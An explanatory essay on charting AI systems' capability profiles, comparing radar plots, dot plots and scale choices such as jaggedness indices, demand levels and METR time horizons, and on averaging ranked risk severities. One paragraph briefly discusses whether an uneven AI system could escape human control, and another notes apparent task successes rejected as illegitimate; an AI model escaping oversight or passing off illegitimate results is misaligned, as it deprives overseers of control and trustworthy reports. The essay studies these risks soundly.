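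An older and much larger experiment found a smaller difference. In *Uncovering Strengths and Weaknesses of Radial Visualizations*, Diehl, Beck and Burch showed 674 people a square or circular grid with one or three coloured cells. The grid appeared for one second, disappeared for another, then came back elsewhere on the screen with one coloured cell missing. Participants had up to four seconds to click where that cell had been. They were right 60% of the time with square grids and 55% with circular ones, and their correct answers took 1.42 and 1.66 seconds respectively.

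People did slightly better with the circular grid when they had only one cell to remember, and also in the second half of the session. Diehl and colleagues suggest that circular charts may be harder to learn but no harder for trained users to read. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment lasted only about three minutes and tested memory for places, a small part of reading a chart.

### Tests of radar plots themselves

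*Off the Radar* (Albo, Lanir and colleagues, 2016) tested radar plots as displays of composite indicators, which combine several measures into one score, as AI indices do. The study compared radar plots with two other circular designs, circle charts and the flower charts of the OECD's Better Life Index, which give each measure its own petal. The radar plot was the least effective and the least liked. Which of the other two worked better depended on the task, though participants strongly preferred the flower charts. Since all three charts were circular, the radar plot's poor result must have more to do with its particular design than with its circular layout.

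The outline is an obvious possible cause. Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Influence of Contour on Similarity Perception of Star Glyphs*, tested it on small charts with three or ten axes and values from 0 to 5, much like the levels in AI profiles. One version had only spokes, each as long as its value, one had spokes and an outline, like a radar plot, and one had only the outline. Twelve visualisation experts and twelve novices saw one chart surrounded by eight others and had to pick the one whose values were closest to the central chart's. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

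The number of axes made the largest difference. With three axes, participants chose correctly in 77% of trials and took about 11 seconds. With ten, they chose correctly in 41% and took about 18 seconds. Removing the outline helped the experts when there were ten axes, but made no significant difference for novices.

In a second experiment, 36 people recruited online chose which of eight charts they thought was most similar. They had no training and weren't told that the charts represented data. Two of the eight options were close in value, so random guessing would pick one of them 25% of the time.

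| Share choosing a chart with the closest values (%) | Spokes only | Spokes and outline | Outline only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment, all participants | 63.0 | 61.5 | 51.6 |
| First experiment, experts with ten axes | 66.7 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| Second experiment, unshaded charts with ten axes | 62.5 | 15.3 | 9.7 |

These mistakes would matter for AI profiles. In the second experiment, when plots had an outline and ten axes, participants chose a rotated copy 69% of the time. A rotated copy has the same values, each moved to the next axis. On an AI profile, that would mean treating a system that is good at mathematics and bad at reasoning as similar to one that is good at reasoning and bad at mathematics. In the first experiment, people also often chose a scaled copy, with every value one lower. A system one level lower on every axis would have a plot with a similar shape, but it could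 pose a very different risk.

In a third experiment, Fuchs and colleagues found that tick marks and gridlines improved people's judgements of charts with outlines, but not of charts with spokes alone. Radar plots have outlines, so it is better to keep their gridlines.

*Kiviat Defense*, by Mantovani, Wentzel and colleagues, reached a much more favourable conclusion about radar plots, also called Kiviat diagrams. The study was prompted partly by arguments in their laboratory, where visiting visualisation researchers opposed the charts and the scientists who used them defended them. Forty participants saw real data on cancer patients, with seven variables per patient, and picked the three patients most similar to a given one. The filled radar plots and the spokes-only charts showed each patient in a separate chart, placed side by side. The parallel coordinates plot showed each patient as a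 line crossing seven vertical axes, one for each variable.

The error in the table is roughly the average number of better matches that participants passed over per choice. The last row shows the calculated error for random picks.

| Chart | Error, 16 patients | Error, 36 patients | Seconds, 16 patients | Seconds, 36 patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filled radar plots | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54 | 48 |
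| Spokes only | 2.6 | 6.2 | 47 | 50 |
| Parallel coordinates | 4.0 | 10.8 | 71 | 58 |
| Random choice | 6.0 | 16.0 | – | – |

People did clearly better at this task with radar plots than with parallel coordinates. They also did better with radar plots than with spokes without an outline, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the outline did no harm than that it helped.

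Part of the disagreement with Fuchs probably comes from the set-up. Mantovani and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment placed the target beside all its possible matches, which made one-to-one comparison easy, and that its ten-axis shapes were harder to recognise. Fuchs also measured similarity by adding up the differences between values, whereas Mantovani and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two profiles and ignores their overall size. Under cosine similarity, (1, 2, 1, 2) and (2, 4, 2, 4) are identical, although the second system is rated twice as high on everything. This measure favours people who judge by shape, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because the charts ranked in the same order when Mantovani and colleagues rescored the answers with ordinary distances.

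The order of the axes affects how people read a radar plot, as well as the area of its shape. *Colour-enhanced star plot glyphs*, by Klippel, Hardisty and colleagues, builds on their earlier finding that a striking feature, such as a single spike, influences how people classify the data. Whether a spike appears depends on which variable is on which spoke.

In *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes*, Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how much the order of the axes matters. Fifteen students sorted sets of 50 eight-axis charts into groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, their median accuracy was 0.69 when neighbouring axes were dissimilar, which produces spikes, and 0.67 when they were similar. Irrelevant axes had a much larger effect, with accuracy falling from 0.85 when all eight axes helped to distinguish the groups to 0.55 when two of them were noise. Leaving out an irrelevant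 axis would probably improve a chart of an AI system's profile more than finding the best order for the rest.

### When a radar plot is a reasonable choice

Radar plots are good for spotting outliers. *MetricsVis* (2019), which describes a tool for evaluating staff in public safety agencies, says that its stacked radar charts show exact values less precisely than tables do. But in an informal interview, the experts who would use the tool said the charts let them quickly find extreme values and the people who contributed most. This is weak evidence because the developers were asking about their own tool, but it fits the finding that people notice spikes.

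A radar plot also shows clearly when one system is ahead on every axis, because its polygon completely encloses the other, as Waymo's encloses AlphaGo's. Unlike a polygon's area, enclosure doesn't depend on the order of the axes. It doesn't depend on the distances between levels either, so the reader can safely draw this conclusion from an ordinal scale. When two outlines cross, each system is ahead on at least one axis, and the reader has to go back to the individual ratings.

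Radar plots should have a moderate number of axes. Mantovani and colleagues got their good results with seven, but expect other designs to do equally well below five, where the polygon is too simple to have a distinctive shape. Fuchs and colleagues found poor accuracy at ten. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four axes and *A Definition of AGI* uses ten, so both fall outside the range where the case for radar plots is strongest.

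Each system should have its own panel. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* found that overlaid profiles quickly became cluttered, so it showed only the best candidates, two at a time. Mantovani and colleagues tried overlaid radar plots in a pilot with five people. With 36 items, participants made 22% more error and took 49% longer than with parallel coordinates, and the researchers dropped overlaid radar plots from the main experiment. Five people is a very small sample, but 36 overlaid polygons are plainly hard to read. Two are manageable, so comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 on one chart is defensible.

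### Choosing a chart for the question

Quadri and Rosen (2021), in *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, reviewed experiments published since 1980 and grouped them by the reader's task, because the best chart depends on it. They warn that researchers have never replicated most of the findings. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* reports that the ranking of seven more basic features of charts, tested on simple shapes, also changed substantially across four tasks. A general ranking of charts would therefore be misleading. The suggestions below combine the experiments above with practical limits on space.

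| What the reader wants to do | Suitable chart | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Look up exact ratings | Table of numbers | Patterns are slow to find |
| Compare several systems on one axis | Dot plot | Equal ratings overlap |
| Compare two systems on a few axes | Grouped bars | Crowded with more systems |
| Find systems with similar profiles | Small radar plots side by side | Shape depends on axis order |
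| See whether two ratings rise together | Parallel coordinates | Only neighbouring axes are easy to compare |
| Scan many systems and many axes | Shaded table | Shades are hard to read as amounts |

Grouped bars put one bar per system side by side for each axis. Like dot plots, they use a shared scale, and Yuan's participants compared single values about equally well with either. They differ mostly in that grouped bars take more space. Four systems on ten axes need forty bars, but a dot plot can fit them into ten rows of four dots.

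Small multiples show each system in its own panel, using the same type of chart, axes and scales. The panels can hold radar plots or dot plots. Separate panels prevent overlap, but the reader has to look from one to another, and *An experiment in graphical perception* found that distance affects accuracy. A single dot plot is better for comparing two systems closely.

Parallel coordinates can show the relationship between two neighbouring axes across hundreds of systems. If systems with more autonomy usually have more efficacy, most of the lines between those two axes run roughly level, and many crossings suggest the opposite. But when each axis has only a few whole-number levels, many lines meet at the same points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo both have a 4 for goal complexity, so without different colours a reader couldn't tell which line leaving that point belongs to which system.

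A shaded table has a row for each system, a column for each axis and a darker cell for a higher rating. It suits a large collection because readers can spot a dark column or a pale row. The cells should still show the numbers, since it is hard to tell level 3 from level 4 by shade alone. A plain table is the safest source of exact ratings, although the European Commission's *Step 10 visualisation*, a guide to presenting composite indicators, cautions that tables may be too detailed and not very attractive.

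### The same four systems as a radar plot and a dot plot

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems are a convenient test of a radar plot with autonomy at the top, efficacy on the right, goal complexity at the bottom and generality on the left. AlphaGo appears as a narrow upright diamond that extends 3 levels up, 2 down and 1 to each side. ChatGPT-3.5 has a squat shape that leans towards the lower left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shape is almost a square standing on one corner, slightly stretched at the bottom. Waymo's shape is the largest, with its left corner pushed in towards the centre.

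These shapes are easy to tell apart in four separate panels, and readers are most likely to remember Waymo's dent. On a single chart, three pairs of corners coincide: AlphaGo and Claude on autonomy, Claude and Waymo on goal complexity, and ChatGPT and Claude on generality. A reader would have to trace the outlines to work out each system's ratings.

A dot plot of the same data has one row per axis and one horizontal scale. The plot below uses names instead of coloured dots.

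| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | | | ChatGPT | AlphaGo, Claude | Waymo | |
| Efficacy | | AlphaGo | ChatGPT | Claude | Waymo | |
| Goal complexity | | | AlphaGo | ChatGPT | Claude, Waymo | |
| Generality | | AlphaGo | Waymo | ChatGPT, Claude | | |

The order of the systems on each axis is now easy to see. Waymo is furthest right on autonomy and efficacy, ties for first on goal complexity and is third on generality. Reordering the rows moves the dots up or down but doesn't change any distance along the scale, and there is no area to misread. Each system's overall profile is harder to see, because its four dots are scattered among the others. Joining them with a faint line helps a little but adds clutter.

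Dot plots can also show uncertainty easily. Suppose other experts might reasonably put each rating one level lower or higher. Claude's dot for autonomy would then have a horizontal line through it from 2 to 4, and Waymo's would have one from 3 to 5. The designer can shift the systems slightly up or down within each row so that the lines don't cover each other. Readers can then see that the two ranges overlap, so a one-level lead may not mean much.

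On a radar plot, the same ranges would run along the spokes, and joining their ends into a band around the polygon would misrepresent the uncertainty. Claude's inner outline would be (2, 2, 3, 2), with an area of 10, and its outer outline (4, 4, 5, 4), with an area of 36. The outer area is 3.6 times the inner one, although the total score is less than twice as high (17 compared with 9). The outer outline also represents a case in which the experts had underrated all four abilities at once, which is unlikely if their mistakes are independent. Short separate lines along the spokes would avoid these problems, but would be hard to read with more than one system on the chart.

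Even on a dot plot, overlapping ranges don't show that two systems may be equal. If a strict expert rates both systems low and a generous one rates both high, the ranges can overlap even though both experts rate the same system higher. When a decision depends on that comparison, the chart should have an extra row showing the difference between the two systems' ratings, with its own range.

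## Choosing the scale for each axis

A dot plot has no area to misread, but its designer still has to choose how to convert each raw test result, such as 13 correct answers out of 15, into a position on a line. There are several common ways to do this, and the choice can even change which of a system's abilities appears to have improved most.

### The same results on four scales

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google models with people on AIME 2025, an invitational mathematics exam scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The table gives the results as percentages, then as distances from the human average in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). The percentiles assume that human scores follow a bell curve.

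| Test and model | Correct (%) | Distance from human average | Human percentile | Wrong (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | +1.99 | 98 | 12 |
| Mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro | 95 | +2.29 | 99 | 5 |
| Visual reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | −1.02 | 15 | 59 |
| Visual reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | +0.47 | 68 | 25 |

Measured by percentage correct, visual reasoning improved about five times as much as mathematics (34 points against 7). In percentiles the difference is far larger (53 points against 1), because a given gain in score changes rank most in the middle of the human range. But the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of 2.4 on both tests, so the two abilities improved equally on a logarithmic scale of errors.

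All four columns are correct. Percentage correct is the easiest to check, but it depends on the mix of questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on AIME problems. We can't tell from that average how likely the model is to solve a particular easy or hard problem.

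Distance from the human average, measured in standard deviations, shows the size of the gap, while a percentile shows only rank. But this distance depends on how much people's scores vary. If people average 90% on one test with a standard deviation of 2 points, a system that scores 96% is 3 standard deviations above average. If they average 50% on another test with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same score is only 2.3 standard deviations above average, although the system beats the average person by 46 points instead of 6.

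The error scale makes most sense when mistakes matter most, for example when nobody checks a system's work. Going from 98% to 99% correct halves the number of failures. But when scores are near 100%, a handful of badly written questions can determine the score.

### The jaggedness profile

Jaggedness is how uneven a system's strengths and weaknesses are compared with those of people. To chart it, Morris and colleagues use the distance from the human average, with a limit on how far any score can go:

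$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the system's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation. Morris and colleagues set the limit $C$ to 3 in their example, so a raw value of 7 becomes 3 and a raw value of −5 becomes −3. On the mathematics exam, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its value is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On the visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, so its value is −1.02. Morris and colleagues draw these values as bars above or below a line for the human average, which shows a weakness more clearly than a short spoke on a radar plot would.

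They also reduce the profile to a single number, the jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of the system's own values:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

$N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar z'$ is the average of the values. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore gets (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro gets (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model is less jagged on these two tests because its weaker ability improved more.

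Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and two tests are far too few to establish a trend. They also describe the people who took the mathematics exam as experts, while the visual puzzles have a more general human baseline. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, the models' scores would almost certainly be further above average, and both models would look more jagged.

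A jaggedness index of 0 means that a system is equally far above or below people at everything, so a system that is uniformly much worse than people and one that is uniformly superhuman both get 0. A lower index also doesn't mean a safer system. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, which would make it harder for the system to escape human control. But they also warn about systems that are superhuman in a narrow field and lack the common sense to work safely. The index can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't record which abilities are strong.

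The limit of 3 handles tasks that no person can do, where the human standard deviation is zero and the formula fails. It also keeps one extreme score on an ordinary task from outweighing all the others. But it hides further growth in abilities already far beyond human ones.

Suppose people do 20 sums a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A program that does 40 is 4 standard deviations above average, and its successor, which does 220, is 40 standard deviations above. On an axis capped at 3, both score 3. Suppose also that on a second task the first program is exactly average and its successor is 1 standard deviation above average.

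| | Sums | Second task | Jaggedness index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First program, no limit | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Successor, no limit | 40 | 1 | 19.5 |
| First program, limit of 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Successor, limit of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |

With the limit, the successor looks smoother, although the gap between its two abilities has grown almost tenfold. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th human percentile, which would put it at about 2.3 or 3.1. A limit set this way would be easier to explain but would hide just as much. A better solution is to end the bar in an arrow when it reaches the limit and print the raw score beside it.

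### Rating the questions instead of the system

Zhou and colleagues rate how much each question demands. They are trying to avoid a scale that depends on the choice of questions, as a percentage does, or on the choice of people, as a distance from the human average does. They wrote 18 scales: 11 for abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five for fields of knowledge, and two for other things that make a question hard. Level 0 means the question makes no demand of that kind, and the top level is "5+". Each level has a written description and three example questions. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

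To place a system on one of these axes, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one the axis measures, and plot the system's success rate at each level of that demand. They then fit a logistic curve and find the level at which the system succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that level is 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

The model answered 62% of the test's questions correctly. If the designers added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the level at which the model succeeds half the time would still be 4.3. This stability is an advantage for a chart that people will use for years, because developers and testers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones.

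The levels also help to predict failures. A system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is two levels too low. This prediction only compares each ability with the demand on the same axis. A radar plot encourages readers to compare levels across axes too, and to assume that a 4 for quantitative reasoning is as impressive as a 4 for natural science.

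One way to give a 4 the same meaning on every axis is to tie the levels to how rare success is among people. On this reading, a task is at level $l$ if 95% of randomly chosen groups of $10^l$ people contain at least one person who succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of people who can do the task. The chance that everyone in a group fails is $(1-p)^{10^l}$, and this has to equal 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10^l} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/10^l} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^l} \approx \frac{3}{10^l}$$

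The approximation works when $p$ is small.

| Level | Group size | Share of people who succeed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.0030% |

From level 2 upwards, about 3 in $10^l$ people succeed at level $l$. Each further level makes success ten times rarer, so the axis is logarithmic in rarity. Llama's 4.3 would mean that it has an even chance of correctly answering science questions that about 1.5 people in 10,000 can answer.

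The 18 axes may not be comparable in this way, partly because at least two of them measure something else. Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and finish the task, so adding up a very long column of figures scores high, although most people could do it with enough patience. Atypicality measures how unlikely the question is to have appeared before in books or on the internet.

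For the other axes, someone would have to check that people's success rates match the levels. Zhou and colleagues report that five people rated a sample of questions and settled on a consensus, and that GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with it. So the descriptions are clear enough to apply consistently, but a rank correlation only measures how similarly the ratings order the questions. Raters could also agree on every level and still be wrong about how many people would succeed.

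Accurate predictions also don't show that the same level is equally rare on every axis. Using the demand levels, Zhou and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer unfamiliar questions correctly, and did so more accurately than methods that work directly from the text. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to choose 0.25% of the questions on a large leaderboard, and predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2%. Both results are good evidence that the levels capture difficulty. But these methods can learn separately how much each axis matters, so they would work even if a 4 in logic were far rarer than a 4 in chemistry.

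Rarity also depends on which population is counted. A simple question in a language that a fifth of one country can read, but only one in 10,000 people worldwide, would be at level 1.1 in that country and level 4.5 for the world. The world's population is also too small to define level 11, since only two or three of the about 8 billion people alive could do a task at level 10. Within a single axis, the levels are still a better basis for a profile than raw percentages, but comparing a 3 on one axis with a 4 on another needs more evidence.

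### Task length on a linear and a logarithmic axis

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty in a unit that everyone knows. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is likely to succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the successes and failures:

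$$\ln\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right) = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

$P$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the time a human takes. Each doubling of $t$ lowers the odds of success by the same factor. $P$ is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often misread it as how long the system works. The system usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

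A length of time has a true zero, so it can go on a linear or a logarithmic axis. The table shows how high four models would appear on a chart 12 centimetres tall. The linear axis runs from 0 to 12 hours and the logarithmic one from 1 minute to 12 hours. GPT-4's figure comes from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and the two Claude figures come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

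| Model | Time horizon | Height, linear axis (cm) | Height, logarithmic axis (cm) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 12.0 | 12.0 |

On the linear axis, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 7 centimetres, more than all earlier progress combined. On the logarithmic axis it is 1.6 centimetres, a quarter of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The linear axis is better for seeing how many hours of human work a system can take on. The logarithmic axis is better for judging whether the pace has changed, because steady doubling makes a straight line. In METR's data from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for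 the period since 2023 as a doubling every 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. At that rate, growth is about sevenfold a year, with a range of 5 to 11.

A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the designer must choose where it starts. If this axis started at 1 second instead of 1 minute, GPT-4 would be 6.2 centimetres up the axis instead of 2.5, and would look half as capable as Opus 4.6 instead of a fifth as capable. The problem is worse on a radar plot, where the spokes meet at a centre that readers naturally take to mean "none".

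Equal distances on the logarithmic time-horizon axis may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted the results of held-out tasks better than the linear one on all 12 of their measures.

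However, when they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into time, the result was almost identical to METR's logarithmic chart. The bend mainly affects GPT-4-era systems. The logarithm of task length is a good approximation for an axis of ability over the range METR has tested. It is unknown whether this would hold for tasks that take a week or a month.

The choice of axis also changes how measurement errors look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. On a logarithmic axis, such an error shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. On a linear axis, it would multiply or divide the height of every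 point by 2.3, making progress look steeper or flatter.

A horizon measured on one kind of task also may not hold for others. METR's tasks are well specified and a computer can score them, which makes them cleaner than most paid work, and METR expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated to METR's scale with those OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones. An axis labelled "task length" should therefore name the kind of task.

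### When a test is nearly solved

Any test eventually becomes too easy to distinguish the most capable systems. On a test of 100 questions, a system whose true success rate is 98% will often score 97 or 99 by chance, and a system that could solve problems ten times harder can't score more than 100. Because of this ceiling effect, a chart can easily make it look as if progress has stopped.

Converting the score to another scale doesn't remove the ceiling. A perfect 15 on the mathematics exam would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect score on the visual puzzles only 1.57. Neither score can reach the limit of 3 in the jaggedness profile. A system that solved every question on both tests would get a jaggedness index of 0.47, and all of that apparent unevenness would come from the tests.

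The same thing has happened to task length. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that the collection was nearly saturated. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the 12-centimetre linear chart, the top of that interval would be 66 centimetres up, off the page. On the logarithmic chart it would be at 15 centimetres, so the uncertainty would look modest.

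Other problems are also worst at this end of the scale. In another analysis, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 40%. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

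The usual remedy is a harder test. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But in one of the new tasks, models had to design tests that METR's researchers would find useful, and the researchers judged that none were. This is the opposite problem, a floor effect. When every model scores zero, the test can't show which is closest to succeeding.

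A new test also breaks the series unless someone runs the old systems on it. For its January version, METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, which is reasonable support for keeping both versions on one axis. Without such overlap, the designer should start a new axis. A system at the ceiling of a test should be plotted as "at least" that level, with an arrow pointing outwards, because a dot would suggest that its ability stops there.

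## What ranked levels can say about the size of risk

Unlike most axes of AI profiles, task length has units. The levels on most other axes are ranked descriptions with no measured distances between them, so the question of whether they rise linearly or exponentially has no answer.

### Renumbering the levels

Suppose the expected harm from systems at four levels of autonomy is 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in some unit. If the levels are numbered 1 to 4, plotting harm against level gives an exponential curve. But the descriptions of the levels don't require those numbers, since any increasing set records the same order. The table shows two other sets.

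| Level | Expected harm | Labelled $L$ | Labelled $10^L$ | Labelled $100^L$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Third | 100 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Highest | 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Shape of the curve | | Exponential | Straight line | Flattening |

With $x = 10^L$ and $y = 100^L$, the same harm $H$ has three formulas:

$$H = 10^{L-1} = \frac{x}{10} = \frac{\sqrt{y}}{10}$$

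If harm rises at every step, a designer can make the graph of harm against level follow any rising curve by choosing which number to give each level. Using each level's harm as its number produces a straight line. To produce a curve $f$, the designer gives a level with harm $H$ the number $f^{-1}(H)$, the point at which $f$ reaches $H$. A claim that risk is exponential in the level of autonomy therefore mostly reflects the designer's choice of numbers.

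Renumbering the levels, while keeping their order, doesn't change whether harm rises, falls or stays the same from one level to the next. It also doesn't change the ratio of harm between two named levels. For example, systems that act without approval might cause ten times the expected harm of systems that must ask first, whatever numbers the two levels have. Someone deciding whether to remove the approval step usually needs to know that ratio.

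"Risk rises tenfold with each level" is therefore acceptable as shorthand for the ratios someone has estimated between levels. It is misleading when a reader extends it to a fifth level, or to a system "halfway" between two levels, because the change from one level's description to the next may be small or enormous.

Sudden jumps are harder to establish than ratios. Suppose harm is 10 at level 3 and 100 at level 4. If the designers had described two more levels in between, with harms of 20 and 50, the same systems would show a gradual rise. Even on a measured axis, the shape of the curve depends on which quantity is plotted. If harm doubles whenever task length doubles, it rises in a straight line against hours but exponentially against the number of doublings.

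### Averaging ranked severities

The same mistake can occur on the vertical axis when severity is given in ranked categories. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method over three rounds in late 2025, so participants could see the group's answers and reasons and then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

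MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology behind the survey, explains one of its charts on a page titled *Severity × Likelihood*. The page uses an illustrative distribution with an average of 2.55. The table shows how that average is calculated, and what happens if each severity level is instead ten times the one before.

| Severity | Probability | Value, counting 1 to 5 | Contribution | Value, ten times each step | Contribution |
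|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Negligible | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor | 30% | 2 | 0.60 | 10 | 3 |
| Substantial | 30% | 3 | 0.90 | 100 | 30 |
| Severe | 15% | 4 | 0.60 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Average | | | 2.55 | | 683 |

Catastrophic outcomes make up 10% of the first average and 73% of the second, even though both reflect the same expert beliefs. Preventing substantial harms would do most to reduce the first average (2.55), while preventing catastrophes would do most to reduce the second (683).

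The survey's definitions imply even larger steps. In MIT FutureTech's table of severity levels, a minor financial loss starts at $10,000, a substantial one at $1 million, a severe one at $100 million and a catastrophic one at $100 billion. Each threshold is a hundred times the previous one, except the last, which is a thousand times. If every loss is at the bottom of its range and negligible losses count as zero, the illustrative distribution gives an expected loss of about $5 billion, and 99.7% of it comes from catastrophic losses. The steps for physical harm are different, so no single factor per level fits both money and lives. Substantial harm means 1 to 99 casualties, severe harm runs up to a million deaths, and catastrophic harm is anything beyond that.

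The published results show how much information an average of ranks can leave out. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations and governments add no further safeguards.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
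| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Competition ranks above concentration of power by average severity but below it by chance of catastrophe. The uncertainty ranges for these two probabilities overlap almost completely, so the survey is poor evidence about which catastrophe is more likely. Ranking the risks still requires deciding how much worse a catastrophe is than a severe harm, and anyone who averages scores from 1 to 5 has already decided this. The average severity of false information is only 0.05 below that of the top-ranked risks, although experts gave it about a 40% lower chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities.

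Safeguards also look less effective on the ranked scale than they do in estimates of the probability of catastrophe. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, or 10 to 15% for a risk rated 3.49. The probability of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, a little over half its previous value, and to 7% for competition, less than half.

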